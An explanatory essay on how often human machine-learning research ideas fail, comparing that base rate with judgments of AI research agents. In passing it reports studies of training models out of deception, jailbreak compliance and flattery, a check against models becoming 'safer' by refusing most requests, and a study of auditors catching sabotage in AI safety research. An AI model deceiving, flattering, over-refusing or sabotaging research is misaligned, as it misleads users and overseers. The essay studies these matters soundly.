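# How often human machine-learning research ideas fail

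## What is counted when an idea fails

Machine-learning researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new way to train a model will help, so they write the code, train the model with and without the change, and compare the scores. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that many of these attempts produce negative results. Few of those results are published, so nobody has a reliable figure for how often human ideas in the field fail.

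The missing figure has begun to matter because of AI research agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and carry out research projects with little human help. A common verdict is that they execute ideas well but are bad at choosing which ones to pursue. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on the same questions as two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' work, and the study concluded that agents could do the engineering but lacked judgment about which approaches to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own models, describes "research taste", the sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, as a human advantage "for now". In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its people still set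 research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which concerns an automated research loop for robot navigation, also says the difficulty is in deciding what to run next and which directions to abandon. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) dissent in part, reporting in *TasteVal* that the best model now outdoes their expert baseline at designing experiments once someone else has chosen the problem.

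An AI agent that spends a week on an idea and finds nothing has failed, but human researchers fail this way too. The failure is evidence of worse judgment only if humans fail less often when their attempts are counted the same way. If nine in ten of the ideas humans choose to test come to nothing, an agent with the same record has not shown worse judgment. This comparison is difficult because people count different things when they talk about failed research.

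### Ideas, directions and runs

An idea is a specific method or hypothesis that an experiment could support or refute, such as "train the model on easy examples before hard ones." A research direction, such as "make better use of the training data," contains many ideas and can succeed even if most of them fail. A run is one execution of an experiment. Testing an idea usually takes many runs, because the researcher has to try several settings and repeat the promising ones from different random starting points.

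A research direction can be hard to tell apart from an idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research proposals written by language models, splits each proposal into contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. In these terms, a direction typically specifies the problem but leaves the approach open, and it becomes an idea once the approach is specific enough to test.

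In an invented example, a researcher wants a small language model to learn more from the same text, and she suspects that the order of the training examples matters. Her baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, is the usual random order. Over two months she tries six ideas in forty runs and publishes one paper.

| Idea | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short examples first | 6 | No better than random order at any setting |
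| 2. Easy examples first | 14 | Four runs beat random order; she publishes the result |
| 3. Hard examples first | 7 | Worse than random order throughout |
| 4. Examples grouped by topic | 5 | A bug reshuffled the data, so the grouping never took effect |
| 5. Extra repeats of examples the model gets wrong | 6 | Worse than random order throughout |
| 6. A changing mixture of easy and hard | 2 | Unclear results; she stopped to meet a deadline |

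The failure rate for the two months is 0% if we count directions, because the only direction led to a publication. It is 83% if we count ideas, because five of the six failed, and 90% if we count runs, because only four of the forty beat random order. All three figures are correct, but the run count is the poorest guide to the researcher's judgment, because ten of the losing runs were part of her search for the right settings for the idea that worked.

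Readers of the paper may never learn about the other five ideas. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), a critique of research habits in the field, notes that authors with a positive result may leave out the negative ones for fear of devaluing their work. If an agent did the same project and kept a full log, a critic comparing that log with the human paper would see a 90% failure rate for the agent and 0% for the humans, even though the work was identical.

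A base rate is the share of ideas in a defined group that fail, or succeed, by a stated criterion. That group is the denominator, and the rate means little unless we know what it includes. Zhong and colleagues compare proposals written by agents with papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. These different denominators suit their purpose, which is to see whether the agents' choices resemble those of a research community. But the human group excludes every idea that never became a paper, so we cannot tell from the comparison whose ideas fail more often.

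Other sciences have the same gap. According to the modelling study *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, nobody can currently calculate accurately what share of the hypotheses tested in most experimental sciences are true. Its authors assumed one in ten, which they thought was fairly optimistic. Some researchers had told them that a much higher share of their own hypotheses were true, so they repeated the analysis with one in two.

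### What counts as success

A failure rate also depends on the success criterion, the stated test that an idea must pass. Several criteria are in use, and the easy-first idea from the invented project could pass some and fail others.

An idea usually counts as failed when the new method does not beat the baseline. Karl and colleagues take the null hypothesis of empirical machine learning to be that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They define a negative result as a failure to reject that hypothesis.

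Under a stricter test, an idea succeeds only if it beats a tuned baseline, an older method whose settings the researcher has adjusted as thoroughly as those of the new one. The researcher had fourteen runs to find good settings for the easy-first order. If random order had one run at its default settings, some or all of the gain may come from the tuning.

Acceptance by a conference or journal appeals as a criterion largely because it is easy to count, but it depends on the reviewers as well as the idea. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that developers who use it to test agents can submit many machine-written papers, report the acceptances and never disclose the rest. Outsiders then can't calculate the acceptance rate because they don't know how many papers were submitted.

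An idea survives a re-test if someone repeats the comparison later, perhaps on new data or with a fairer baseline, and still finds the advantage. Karl and colleagues have a separate category for failures at this stage, where an established method performs worse than its reputation suggested. Adoption means that other people use the method in their own work, and it can lag far behind publication. In *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2023) say that new methods in biostatistics appear at a very high rate and that many are not yet trustworthy enough to adopt.

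An idea does not have to meet these criteria in order. A method can spread through shared code without passing peer review, and an accepted paper can rest on a weak baseline. Even on a single criterion, the result depends on the threshold. An idea that raises accuracy by six points succeeds if the threshold is five points and fails if it is eight. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents set such a threshold for each small experiment they proposed, before anyone ran it. He notes that whether an experiment passes depends on where the agent set the threshold, even though it is natural to read a pass as success.

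### Refuted, badly executed and abandoned ideas

Five of the six ideas in the invented project count as failures, but the evidence goes against only three. An idea is refuted when a sound test, large enough to detect the hoped-for gain, does not find it. Grouping by topic never had such a test because of the bug, and the changing mixture had only two runs, too few to show whether it works. The failure rate could therefore be as low as 50%, if both of those ideas would have worked, or as high as 83%, if neither would. Leaving them out gives 75%, or three failures among the four ideas that had a fair test.

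Kanke's procedure distinguishes between experiments that produce no usable output, experiments that run but are unsound, and sound experiments that miss their threshold. An experiment is unsound if its code departs from the registered plan or its test is invalid. Reviewers separately judge whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, counts against it, or does neither. An experiment may miss an ambitious threshold and still support its hypothesis, or clear its threshold without settling whether the hypothesis is true.

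Abandoned ideas are the hardest to classify. Karl and colleagues remark that researchers may quickly drop a method that does not beat the state of the art, since they are unlikely to get it published. Dropping weak ideas early is part of good judgment, but it leaves no proof that the ideas were weak. Kirgis and colleagues describe AI agents that discarded reasonable hypotheses after tests too small to settle them. Counting those hypotheses as refuted would attribute a fault in the agents' testing to their ideas.

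### The filter formula

A filter is any step that lets some ideas through and drops others. The same formula applies to every filter, including a researcher's choice of what to test and peer review.

Suppose that a share *p* of ideas are good by some stated criterion, and that a filter passes a good idea with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. Out of *N* ideas, *Npa* good ones and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* bad ones get through. The share of good ideas among those that pass is therefore

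*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 10 of 100 ideas are good, and a filter passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then nine good ideas and nine bad ones get through. Half of the survivors are good, although only a tenth of the original ideas were. Anyone who takes these eighteen for the whole group will overestimate the researchers' success rate by a factor of five. Judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter is called survivorship bias.

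The formula applies Bayes' theorem, and the same calculation is used in medicine to interpret diagnostic tests. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, popularized it for estimating what share of statistically significant findings are true. He wrote *R* for the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, α for the chance that a false relationship passes the test, and β for the chance that a true one fails it. His expression for the share is (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α), which becomes the formula above when *p* = *R*/(*R* + 1), *a* = 1 − β and *b* = α.

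A filter multiplies the odds that an idea is good, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the ratio *a*/*b*. In the example, a ratio of 9 turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. A filter that passes good and bad ideas at the same rate (*a* = *b*) reduces the number of ideas without changing the share that are good. When good ideas are rare, even a small *b* can let through more bad ideas than good ones.

In practice *b* tends to rise. Ioannidis allows for this with a bias term *u*, the share of would-be negative results that researchers present as positive. Bias raises *a* to *a* + *u*(1 − *a*) and *b* to *b* + *u*(1 − *b*). With *u* = 0.1 in the example, the filter passes on average 9.1 good ideas and 17.1 bad ones, and the share of passing ideas that are good drops from 50% to 35%. In machine learning, tuning a new method harder than its baseline can have this effect. Repeated tries also raise *b*, from 10% to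 65% if a bad idea gets ten independent tries at the same test and needs to pass only once.

Ioannidis's algebra is sound, but his inputs are debatable. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that more claims are false than many people suspect, but argue that his proof that most are false is partly circular, because his model assumes that every study has low evidential value. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports the criticism that his assumptions are pessimistic, and describes his framework as treating every hypothesis as either true or false. That simplification matters in machine learning, where methods differ by degrees, so "good" has no definite meaning until someone states a criterion, and a stricter criterion makes *p* smaller.

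### From idea to adopted method

The first filter is choice, which happens before any code exists. A researcher thinks of many ideas, discusses some with colleagues, and tests a few. The ideas she drops at this stage usually leave no record. The next filter is execution, when she implements the chosen ideas and compares them with a baseline. This removes most of the bad ideas and also some good ones that she implemented badly. To pass the publication filter, she must decide to write the work up and reviewers must accept it. Finished but unpublished results, most of them negative, accumulate in what researchers call the file drawer. Some published methods are then re-tested, and some are adopted.

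Heinze and colleagues divide the development of a statistical method, from new idea to established method, into four phases modelled on those of drug development. Phase I introduces the idea with logical argument or proofs. Phase II tests it empirically in a narrow setting, and phase III does so in a wider range of settings. *Equality, equity, diversity, and inclusion principles* summarises phase IV as drawing together the evidence about a method and uncovering previously unnoticed behaviour. A method can get through execution and publication with only phase II evidence.

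The share of good ideas among those that pass one filter is the *p* for the next. In the example, eighteen ideas passed the first filter and half of them were good. A second filter of the same quality would pass about nine of the eighteen, and 90% of those would be good. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) similarly argues that replication raises the share of true findings among those that survive it.

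The jump from 50% to 90% requires the second filter to make its mistakes independently of the first. If the re-test uses the same poorly tuned baseline as the original experiment, most of the bad ideas that passed the first time will pass again. McElreath and Smaldino (2015) modelled hypothesis formation, publication bias and replication together in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, and they similarly warn that the factors that make first findings unreliable make replications unreliable too. In their model, the reliability of research depends most on the false-positive rate (*b* in the formula) and the base rate of true hypotheses (*p*).

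## Human ideas carried out regardless of promise

To measure how often ideas fail, researchers have to carry out every idea in a group, including the weak ones they would normally drop. Two teams have come close to this with human machine-learning ideas, nineteen in one study and thirty in the other. Both teams mainly wanted to compare humans with AI, so they focused on average scores and best results, but their figures still put limits on how many of the human ideas failed.

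### Nineteen prompting ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used ideas from their earlier study, in which 49 researchers wrote one set of proposals and a language-model agent wrote another. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model to get better answers without retraining it. They covered seven topics, including factual accuracy, social bias and mathematics, and each was small enough to carry out within three months.

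The team recruited 43 researchers to do the work and gave each a random idea from the topics they said they knew, so nobody could pick the most promising proposal. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. They spent 103 hours on average writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a four-page paper. A separate group of 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote four or five reviews of each project.

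The researchers could change the details of an experiment but not the method. They made about three changes to each human idea, most often to the wording of the prompts, the dataset or the language model under test. Sometimes they added stronger baselines. The team stopped and excluded one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent most of the method.

Other reviewers had scored the written proposals in the earlier study, so Si and colleagues could compare each idea's scores before and after the experiments.

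| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The review form defined most points on these scales. For effectiveness after execution, a 3 meant that the method was mostly on par with existing baselines, a 5 meant mixed results with gains that tended to be very small, and a 6 meant noticeable improvements on some tests without losses on the others. The average human idea scored 4.78, just below "mixed results". For the overall score, a 4 meant rejection by a major AI conference and a 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold. The average human project scored two points short of acceptance, even though reviewers were told to apply the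 standards of a short paper.

The first reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas well, but not the effectiveness of individual ideas. The average score hardly moved, from 4.83 to 4.78, because some ideas did much better than expected and others much worse, and the differences cancelled out. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For the overall score it was 0.16. Nineteen ideas are too few to show that early ratings are useless, though, because a measured correlation of 0.02 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.47.

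The overall score fell by 0.63, although the scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness did not change. Si and colleagues categorized the reviewers' comments and found that the two groups had judged different things. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of a finished project could also see missing baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. They gave the human projects 5.38 for soundness, between "somewhat unsound" and "reasonably sound", so some of the low overall scores reflect weaknesses in the experiments rather than the ideas.

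Of the 66 people who started the trial, 23 did not finish. One left because of the vague idea, and Si and colleagues attribute the other departures to personal reasons. If people were more likely to leave for such reasons when their experiments were going badly, the completed projects would make the ideas look better than they were.

### How many of the nineteen failed

Si and colleagues report scores but not how many ideas beat their baselines. The most likely source of a count is a later paper that used the same projects, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), but it does not say how many ideas beat their baselines or how many of those were human. The paper describes a system built to forecast which of two methods would do better in an experiment. One test of the system used 35 of the executed ideas, about half of them human, each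 paired with its baseline. The winner of each pair was the one that did better on more of the benchmarks (standard tests). Excluding ties left 33 pairs.

They report that their system correctly forecast 21 of the 33 outcomes (63.6%). This figure measures the system's accuracy, not how often the ideas beat their baselines. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many ideas won. If 22 of the 33 ideas had lost, always predicting that the baseline would win would have been right 67% of the time.

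Counting wins on this criterion might also make the ideas look better than the reviewers' scores do. An idea that slightly improves three of five benchmarks would win its pair, but a reviewer could fairly call the same outcome "mixed results" and give it a 5.

For the stricter criterion of acceptance by a major conference, the published scores do set a limit. The 85 reviews of human projects gave an average overall score of 4.00, with a standard deviation of 1.59. (The average in the table is slightly lower because it gives every project equal weight.) If many projects had averaged 6 or more, the scores would have been more spread out than this. Cantelli's inequality makes the point exact. It states that the share of values lying at least *d* above the average cannot exceed

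σ² / (σ² + *d*²),

where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 1.59 and *d* = 2, the limit is 39%, or about 33 of the 85 reviews. Each project had at least four reviews, so no more than eight projects can have averaged 6 or higher. At least eleven of the nineteen human ideas, or 58%, therefore fell below the acceptance threshold.

The true figure is probably higher, because the inequality allows for the most favorable arrangement of scores that fits the average and the spread. Si and colleagues also printed eight randomly selected projects in full. The three human ones had average overall scores of 5.3, 4.0 and 3.0, and none of the eight reached 6. For effectiveness, the inequality shows only that at least four human ideas fell short of "reasonably effective", because the average is closer to 6 and the scores vary more.

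The verdict on the best of the three printed human projects depends heavily on the criterion. Its goal was to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model screens questions for forbidden topics, others answer or deflect them, and a last copy checks the replies. The researcher who carried out the project tested the system on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A low score means successful forgetting, and blind guessing gives about 25%. The system scored between 24.6% and 27.2%, lower than all three rival methods in every subject.

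This idea succeeded by the criterion of beating the baseline. Reviewers of the proposal had expected an effectiveness score of only 4.0. Reviewers of the completed work gave it 7.0 for effectiveness but 5.3 overall, which is still a rejection.

The system's lead over the baselines might have been narrower if they had been tuned too. The researcher used an automated tool to search for better prompts for the system, but the four-page paper describes no similar search for the baselines. Before the search, at least one baseline beat the system in each subject. In cybersecurity, for example, the system scored 31.7% and a fixed instruction to the model scored 26.7%, where lower is better. But that instruction also cut the model's score on a test of conversation from 7.99 to 1.92, so the new system may well have been the better choice even without the tuning.

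An idea can count as a failure in the trial and still lead to a publication. Several of the researchers later turned their projects into papers. At a 2025 workshop, one of them, Sharad Duwal, presented a method for getting models to decline questions they can't answer reliably. The method appears to have grown out of the human idea "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge", which the reviewers had scored at 4.0. Workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conferences, so the acceptance is compatible with the reviewers' score.

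### The AI ideas in the same trial

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure when reviewers judged the proposals, but lower on every measure after the experiments. Their average effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points and their overall score by 1.98, both significantly larger drops than those of the human ideas.

It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. If we treat all 181 reviews as independent, the human lead is significant on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when Si and colleagues used one average per idea, none of the differences was significant. The same calculation that gave at least 11 failures among the 19 human ideas gives at least 19 among the 24 AI ideas. Both numbers are minimums, so we can't use them to determine which group failed more often.

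Part of the fall came from proposals that included more work than anyone was going to do. The agent often proposed studies with expert judges or native speakers. One such plan, for a method called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", impressed the proposal's reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped the human study from six AI ideas in this way, and from none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out hardly changes the result, so most of the fall must have other causes. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and its scores are a poor guide to what current systems would propose.

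The human ideas had no comparable drop in expected effectiveness, but reviewers of the proposals had started with low expectations, and on average the ideas did not work especially well.

### Thirty ideas for changing a model's behavior

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested methods for training language models out of ten unwanted behaviors, such as deceiving users, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. AI agents worked on all ten. For comparison, the team paid 28 researchers to propose methods and tested those too. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviors. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven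 of the ten behaviors.

The team implemented each accepted idea as its author described it. They trained a small open model three times from different random starting points, for about half an hour on a single processor, and scored the result on three to five benchmarks for the relevant behavior.

For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

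Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. On one test of whether a model sticks to its source document, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.70 would have closed 29% of the gap between the baseline and the optimum. A method that leaves the score unchanged gets 0, and one that lowers it gets a negative number.

The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method scores zero if any fraction is zero, and the team also gave a zero to any method that made a benchmark worse. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark and 50% on another but widens it by 2% on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 36%. A method that closes 20% on all three scores 20%. The rule favors methods that change the behavior over those that only change the answers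 to one test.

This criterion of success is demanding. If an idea has a 70% chance of improving any one benchmark, and the benchmarks are independent, it has a 34% chance of improving all of three and a 17% chance of improving all of five. In practice, an idea that helps on one benchmark is likely to help on related ones, so the penalty is smaller, but it does not disappear. Measurement error adds to it. The benchmarks had around 200 examples on average, and at that size a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A small but real gain can therefore easily register as a loss and reduce the whole score to zero.

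A method also had to pass a capability check, because a model can become safer by becoming less useful, for instance by refusing most requests. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified it if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's. This check was lenient. With the number of questions they used, a model could lose about 11 to 13 points on one of the tests before it failed.

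At least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero on only four of the seven behaviors. On one of the other three, every human idea scored zero. On another, the best idea reduced the unwanted behavior but failed the capability check, so it counts as a failure by the study's criterion even though it had the effect on the behavior that its author predicted.

Chen and colleagues report this result by behavior rather than by idea, so it gives only a wide range for the failure rate of ideas. Four behaviors had at least one success and three had none, so at least four ideas succeeded and at least three failed. Between three and 26 of the 30 ideas therefore failed, or 10% to 87%.

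We can roughly estimate the failure rate by assuming that every idea had the same chance of failing, *f*, and that the ideas failed independently. There were about 4.3 ideas per behavior, so the chance that all the ideas for one behavior failed is *f* raised to the power 4.3. This happened for three of the seven behaviors, so *f* is about 82%. Seven behaviors are too few for a precise estimate, and an underlying rate between about 58% and 95% would fit. If some behaviors are easier to fix than others, the ideas did not fail independently. Several ideas for the same behavior may then have succeeded together, and the failure rate would be lower than 82%.

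### The effect of forbidding revision

Most researchers would object that in both tests, the people who proposed the ideas handed them over and had no further part in the work. An idea seldom works as first written, so its author runs a small experiment, sees what goes wrong and changes something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and so decline to treat their result as a direct comparison between humans and agents.

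A zero in Chen and colleagues' study is weaker evidence against an idea than a poor score in the prompting trial. In the prompting trial, someone spent over a hundred hours on each idea and could adjust the settings and the wording of the prompts, as long as the method stayed the same. Each idea got many runs, although its author had no say in them. Chen and colleagues repeated each training run three times, which evens out chance differences between runs but does not find better settings.

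The best human proposal for reducing deception shows how a project can lose the adjustments its author apparently expected to make after seeing some results. The idea was to train the model on its own honest answers, so that it would answer a question under pressure the same way it would answer the plain question. The author described the training settings as starting values that someone should tune, and predicted that the choice of which saved version of the model to keep would matter more than any of them. She also included a remedy in case the training damaged the model's other abilities.

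The agents' best method for deception had the same core mechanism as the human idea but closed more of the gap, 82%. The agents could see the score of every earlier attempt during their search, while the human author arrived at much the same concept without that feedback. The two methods differed in their details, so we can't say how much of the difference in results came from the search. But the lower human score isn't a sign that the author picked a bad idea.

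Chen and colleagues also started 30 new agent runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully at first. They could then revise it, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both sets of runs ended with similar scores.

The human ideas may have been as good a starting point as the agents' own, and many may have scored badly only because nobody had revised them. Or the agents may have searched so widely that the starting point stopped mattering. In a related test on jailbreaks, the team gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods. If the agents had mostly abandoned the human ideas by the end, their final scores are weak evidence of whether those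 ideas could have been made to work.

The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but its form is simple. Let *q* be the share of ideas that work as first written, and *r* the share of the remaining ideas that revision would rescue. With revision, the success rate is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

If one idea in five works on the first try and revision fixes a quarter of the rest, the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Neither study measured *r*, the fraction of failed ideas that revision fixes, and it probably varies a good deal between kinds of research.

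Some of the rescued ideas would not be real successes, because each revision gives a bad idea another chance to pass the test by luck. A researcher can guard against this by testing the final version on new data.

Revision also makes it harder to decide what counts as one idea. Changing the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) in the deception proposal would still test the same idea, but replacing the training method would create a new idea within the same research direction. One-shot tests avoid this problem because they fix every idea in advance. Their failure rates fairly measure how often first proposals fail, but will overstate how often a researcher ends a project with nothing.

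### Selection before execution

The ideas in both studies had already passed some filters, so they were not a random sample of researchers' ideas. There are reasons to suspect that they were worse than usual, but also that they were better.

The human ideas in the prompting trial may not have been the experts' best. Wen and colleagues say the experts came up with them "on the spot". The experts had also agreed that whoever carried out an idea could take ownership of the project and publish it, so a researcher with a very promising idea had good reason to keep it to herself. But they were specialists who knew their proposals would be judged, and they probably didn't submit the first idea they thought of.

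Chen and colleagues put their contributors through more checks. Each contributor worked on the behavior they felt most confident of fixing and knew which benchmarks the team would use. A second expert then reviewed each proposal for technical soundness and could request changes or reject it, in which case another contributor took the place. The 30 ideas had all passed this review, so the failure rate for all the proposals would presumably have been higher. Chen and colleagues caution that their contributors may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

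The two studies selected their AI ideas differently. In the prompting trial, the team drew both the AI and the human ideas at random from the available proposals, before anyone had seen results. In the study of unwanted behaviors, the reported AI method was the best of roughly 150 that the agents had trained and scored for each behavior, while the human side had about four ideas per behavior. Even if the typical human and AI ideas had been equally good, the best of 150 would very likely have beaten the best of four.

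The kind of research also matters. These teams could carry out every idea because prompting methods and half-hour training runs take little time and computing to test. When tests are this quick, a researcher has little reason to think hard before trying an idea, and she loses little if many of them fail. Someone who needs weeks of computing time for a single test will probably discard more ideas beforehand, so her failure rate per tested idea could be lower even if her ideas were no better to begin with. Si and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to ideas that need complex modeling or large-scale training.

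## How well researchers predict which ideas will work

A researcher who drops an idea before testing it is making a forecast. If her forecasts are better than guesses, the ideas she tests will succeed more often than the ones she drops would have. Otherwise, she is only testing fewer ideas. Testing researchers' forecasts means showing them ideas without the results and comparing their predictions with what happened.

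### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind to get a human baseline for their forecasting system. They took pairs of methods from recent papers on language processing, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked experts which method had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper because differences in data or settings can make scores from separate papers incomparable.

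The 45 pairs covered five topics: long texts, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), reasoning, agents and efficiency. The team recruited five researchers for each topic. These researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% of them had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment and explained it in writing. The team excluded three of the 225 judgments because the researcher had already read about both methods.

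The majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some foresight, but probably not much. Voting should also have amplified any skill they had. If five experts are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time.

The best expert in each topic did better, getting 60.0% right across the five topics. But Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so the figure partly reflects luck. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and the best of five people guessing at random would get about 69% of nine pairs right. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the experts could predict results.

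The experts also agreed little with each other. On average, each sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. One mistake they tended to share was favoring the more mathematically complex method in pairs where it had lost.

The team's fine-tuned language model got 64.4% of the same pairs right, under a stricter rule that marked an answer wrong if it changed with the order of the two methods.

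The 45 pairs came from a larger test set. Wen and colleagues give its size as 1,585 pairs in both the preprint and the conference version, and the expert result is the same in both. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, describe the set they obtained from the team as 1,750 pairs.

### Was the test fair to the experts?

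The pairs may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them "challenging" in their introduction, although their methods section says only that they sampled six to twelve pairs per topic. Their model also did worse on these 45 pairs, getting 64.4% right compared with 77% on the full test set. If the pairs had been typical, it would have had only about a 4% chance of scoring that low. But the full set also includes pairs from fields such as computer vision and robotics, so results in language processing may be harder to predict.

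Some pairs may have been close to ties, since a method could win by a tiny margin on most benchmarks. Mule and colleagues built a separate collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and sorted them by the gap between the two scores. One of their trained models was right on 71% of the pairs with small gaps and about 85% of those with medium or large gaps. Human experts might also do better on pairs with larger gaps, but GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, was right on 62% of the pairs with small gaps and 56% of those with large ones.

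Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment can give different scores when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this effect by running 24 experiments nine times each. They expressed forecasting errors as a fraction of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. On this scale, someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still miss by at least 0.21, while someone who always predicted a repeat of the best score so far would miss by 0.56. Chance variation therefore explains only part of the difficulty, and a skilled forecaster could do much better than this simple rule, at least on tasks like theirs, which they designed to have little noise.

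Nine minutes is also much less time than a researcher would normally take before committing to an idea. She might first read related papers, ask colleagues and try a small version. But knowing a project well does not guarantee good forecasts. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers forecast the main results of each of six experiments. They did poorly, even though the group always included the person running the experiment.

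Research judgment may also depend less on forecasting than on responding well to results, a skill that forecasts made before any experiment cannot measure. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their experts 4 to 16 hours to read about the field, then up to 40 hours of computing time to run experiments one after another. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

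Another objection is that both methods in each pair had appeared in a published paper, either as the new proposal or as something worth comparing it with, so experts who are good at spotting hopeless ideas had little chance to show it. But the reviewers in the prompting trial judged unpublished proposals, and their ratings hardly correlated with the results either.

The correct answers came from the published results. If researchers tuned their new method more than the baseline, an expert who correctly thought the baseline was better would be marked wrong. The 48.9% therefore measures how well experts predict what papers report, which may differ from what a fair comparison would find.

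Finally, researchers have to choose which problems to work on, but the test chose the problem for them. Two 2026 studies look at broader decisions, but they measure agreement with other researchers. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten participants chose between a research direction that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative. They picked the recommended one in 58 of 95 choices (61%). For *SciΠvot* (2026), thirteen PhD students and postdocs read the records of unfamiliar projects and judged which of two plans reflected a senior researcher's correction. They were right in 73.4% of 248 cases, with an AI assistant available to explain the records. Researchers evidently share some views about what is worth doing, but neither study shows whether those views lead to better results.

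### Does confidence help?

The experts in Wen and colleagues' test had to answer every question, but a researcher choosing her own project can skip ideas she is unsure about. This helps if she is right more often when she feels confident.

The evidence comes from outside machine learning, and it conflicts on whether forecasters can tell when they are likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, a test of forecasts in the natural sciences, human experts were right only about 20% of the time, but they could tell which of their predictions were more reliable. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested forecasts of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience were right on 48.5% of their answers about 50 tests, and on 49.3% of those they felt highly confident about. Their majority vote did no better,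 getting 24 of the 50 right. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which more than 200 practitioners tried to forecast eight tests, and nobody won the prize offered for getting six right.

If machine-learning researchers are like the scientists, they can improve their success rate by pursuing only ideas that feel certain, but this won't help if they are like the product testers.

### How much a chooser's skill adds

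The filter formula shows how much foresight raises a researcher's success rate. Suppose that 10 of her 100 ideas are good, and that she chooses to test 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. She then tests six good ideas and 27 bad ones, so 18% of the ideas she tests are good, compared with 10% if she had no skill at choosing. Her skill nearly doubles the success rate, but 82% of the ideas she tests still fail, and she never tests four of the ten good ones.

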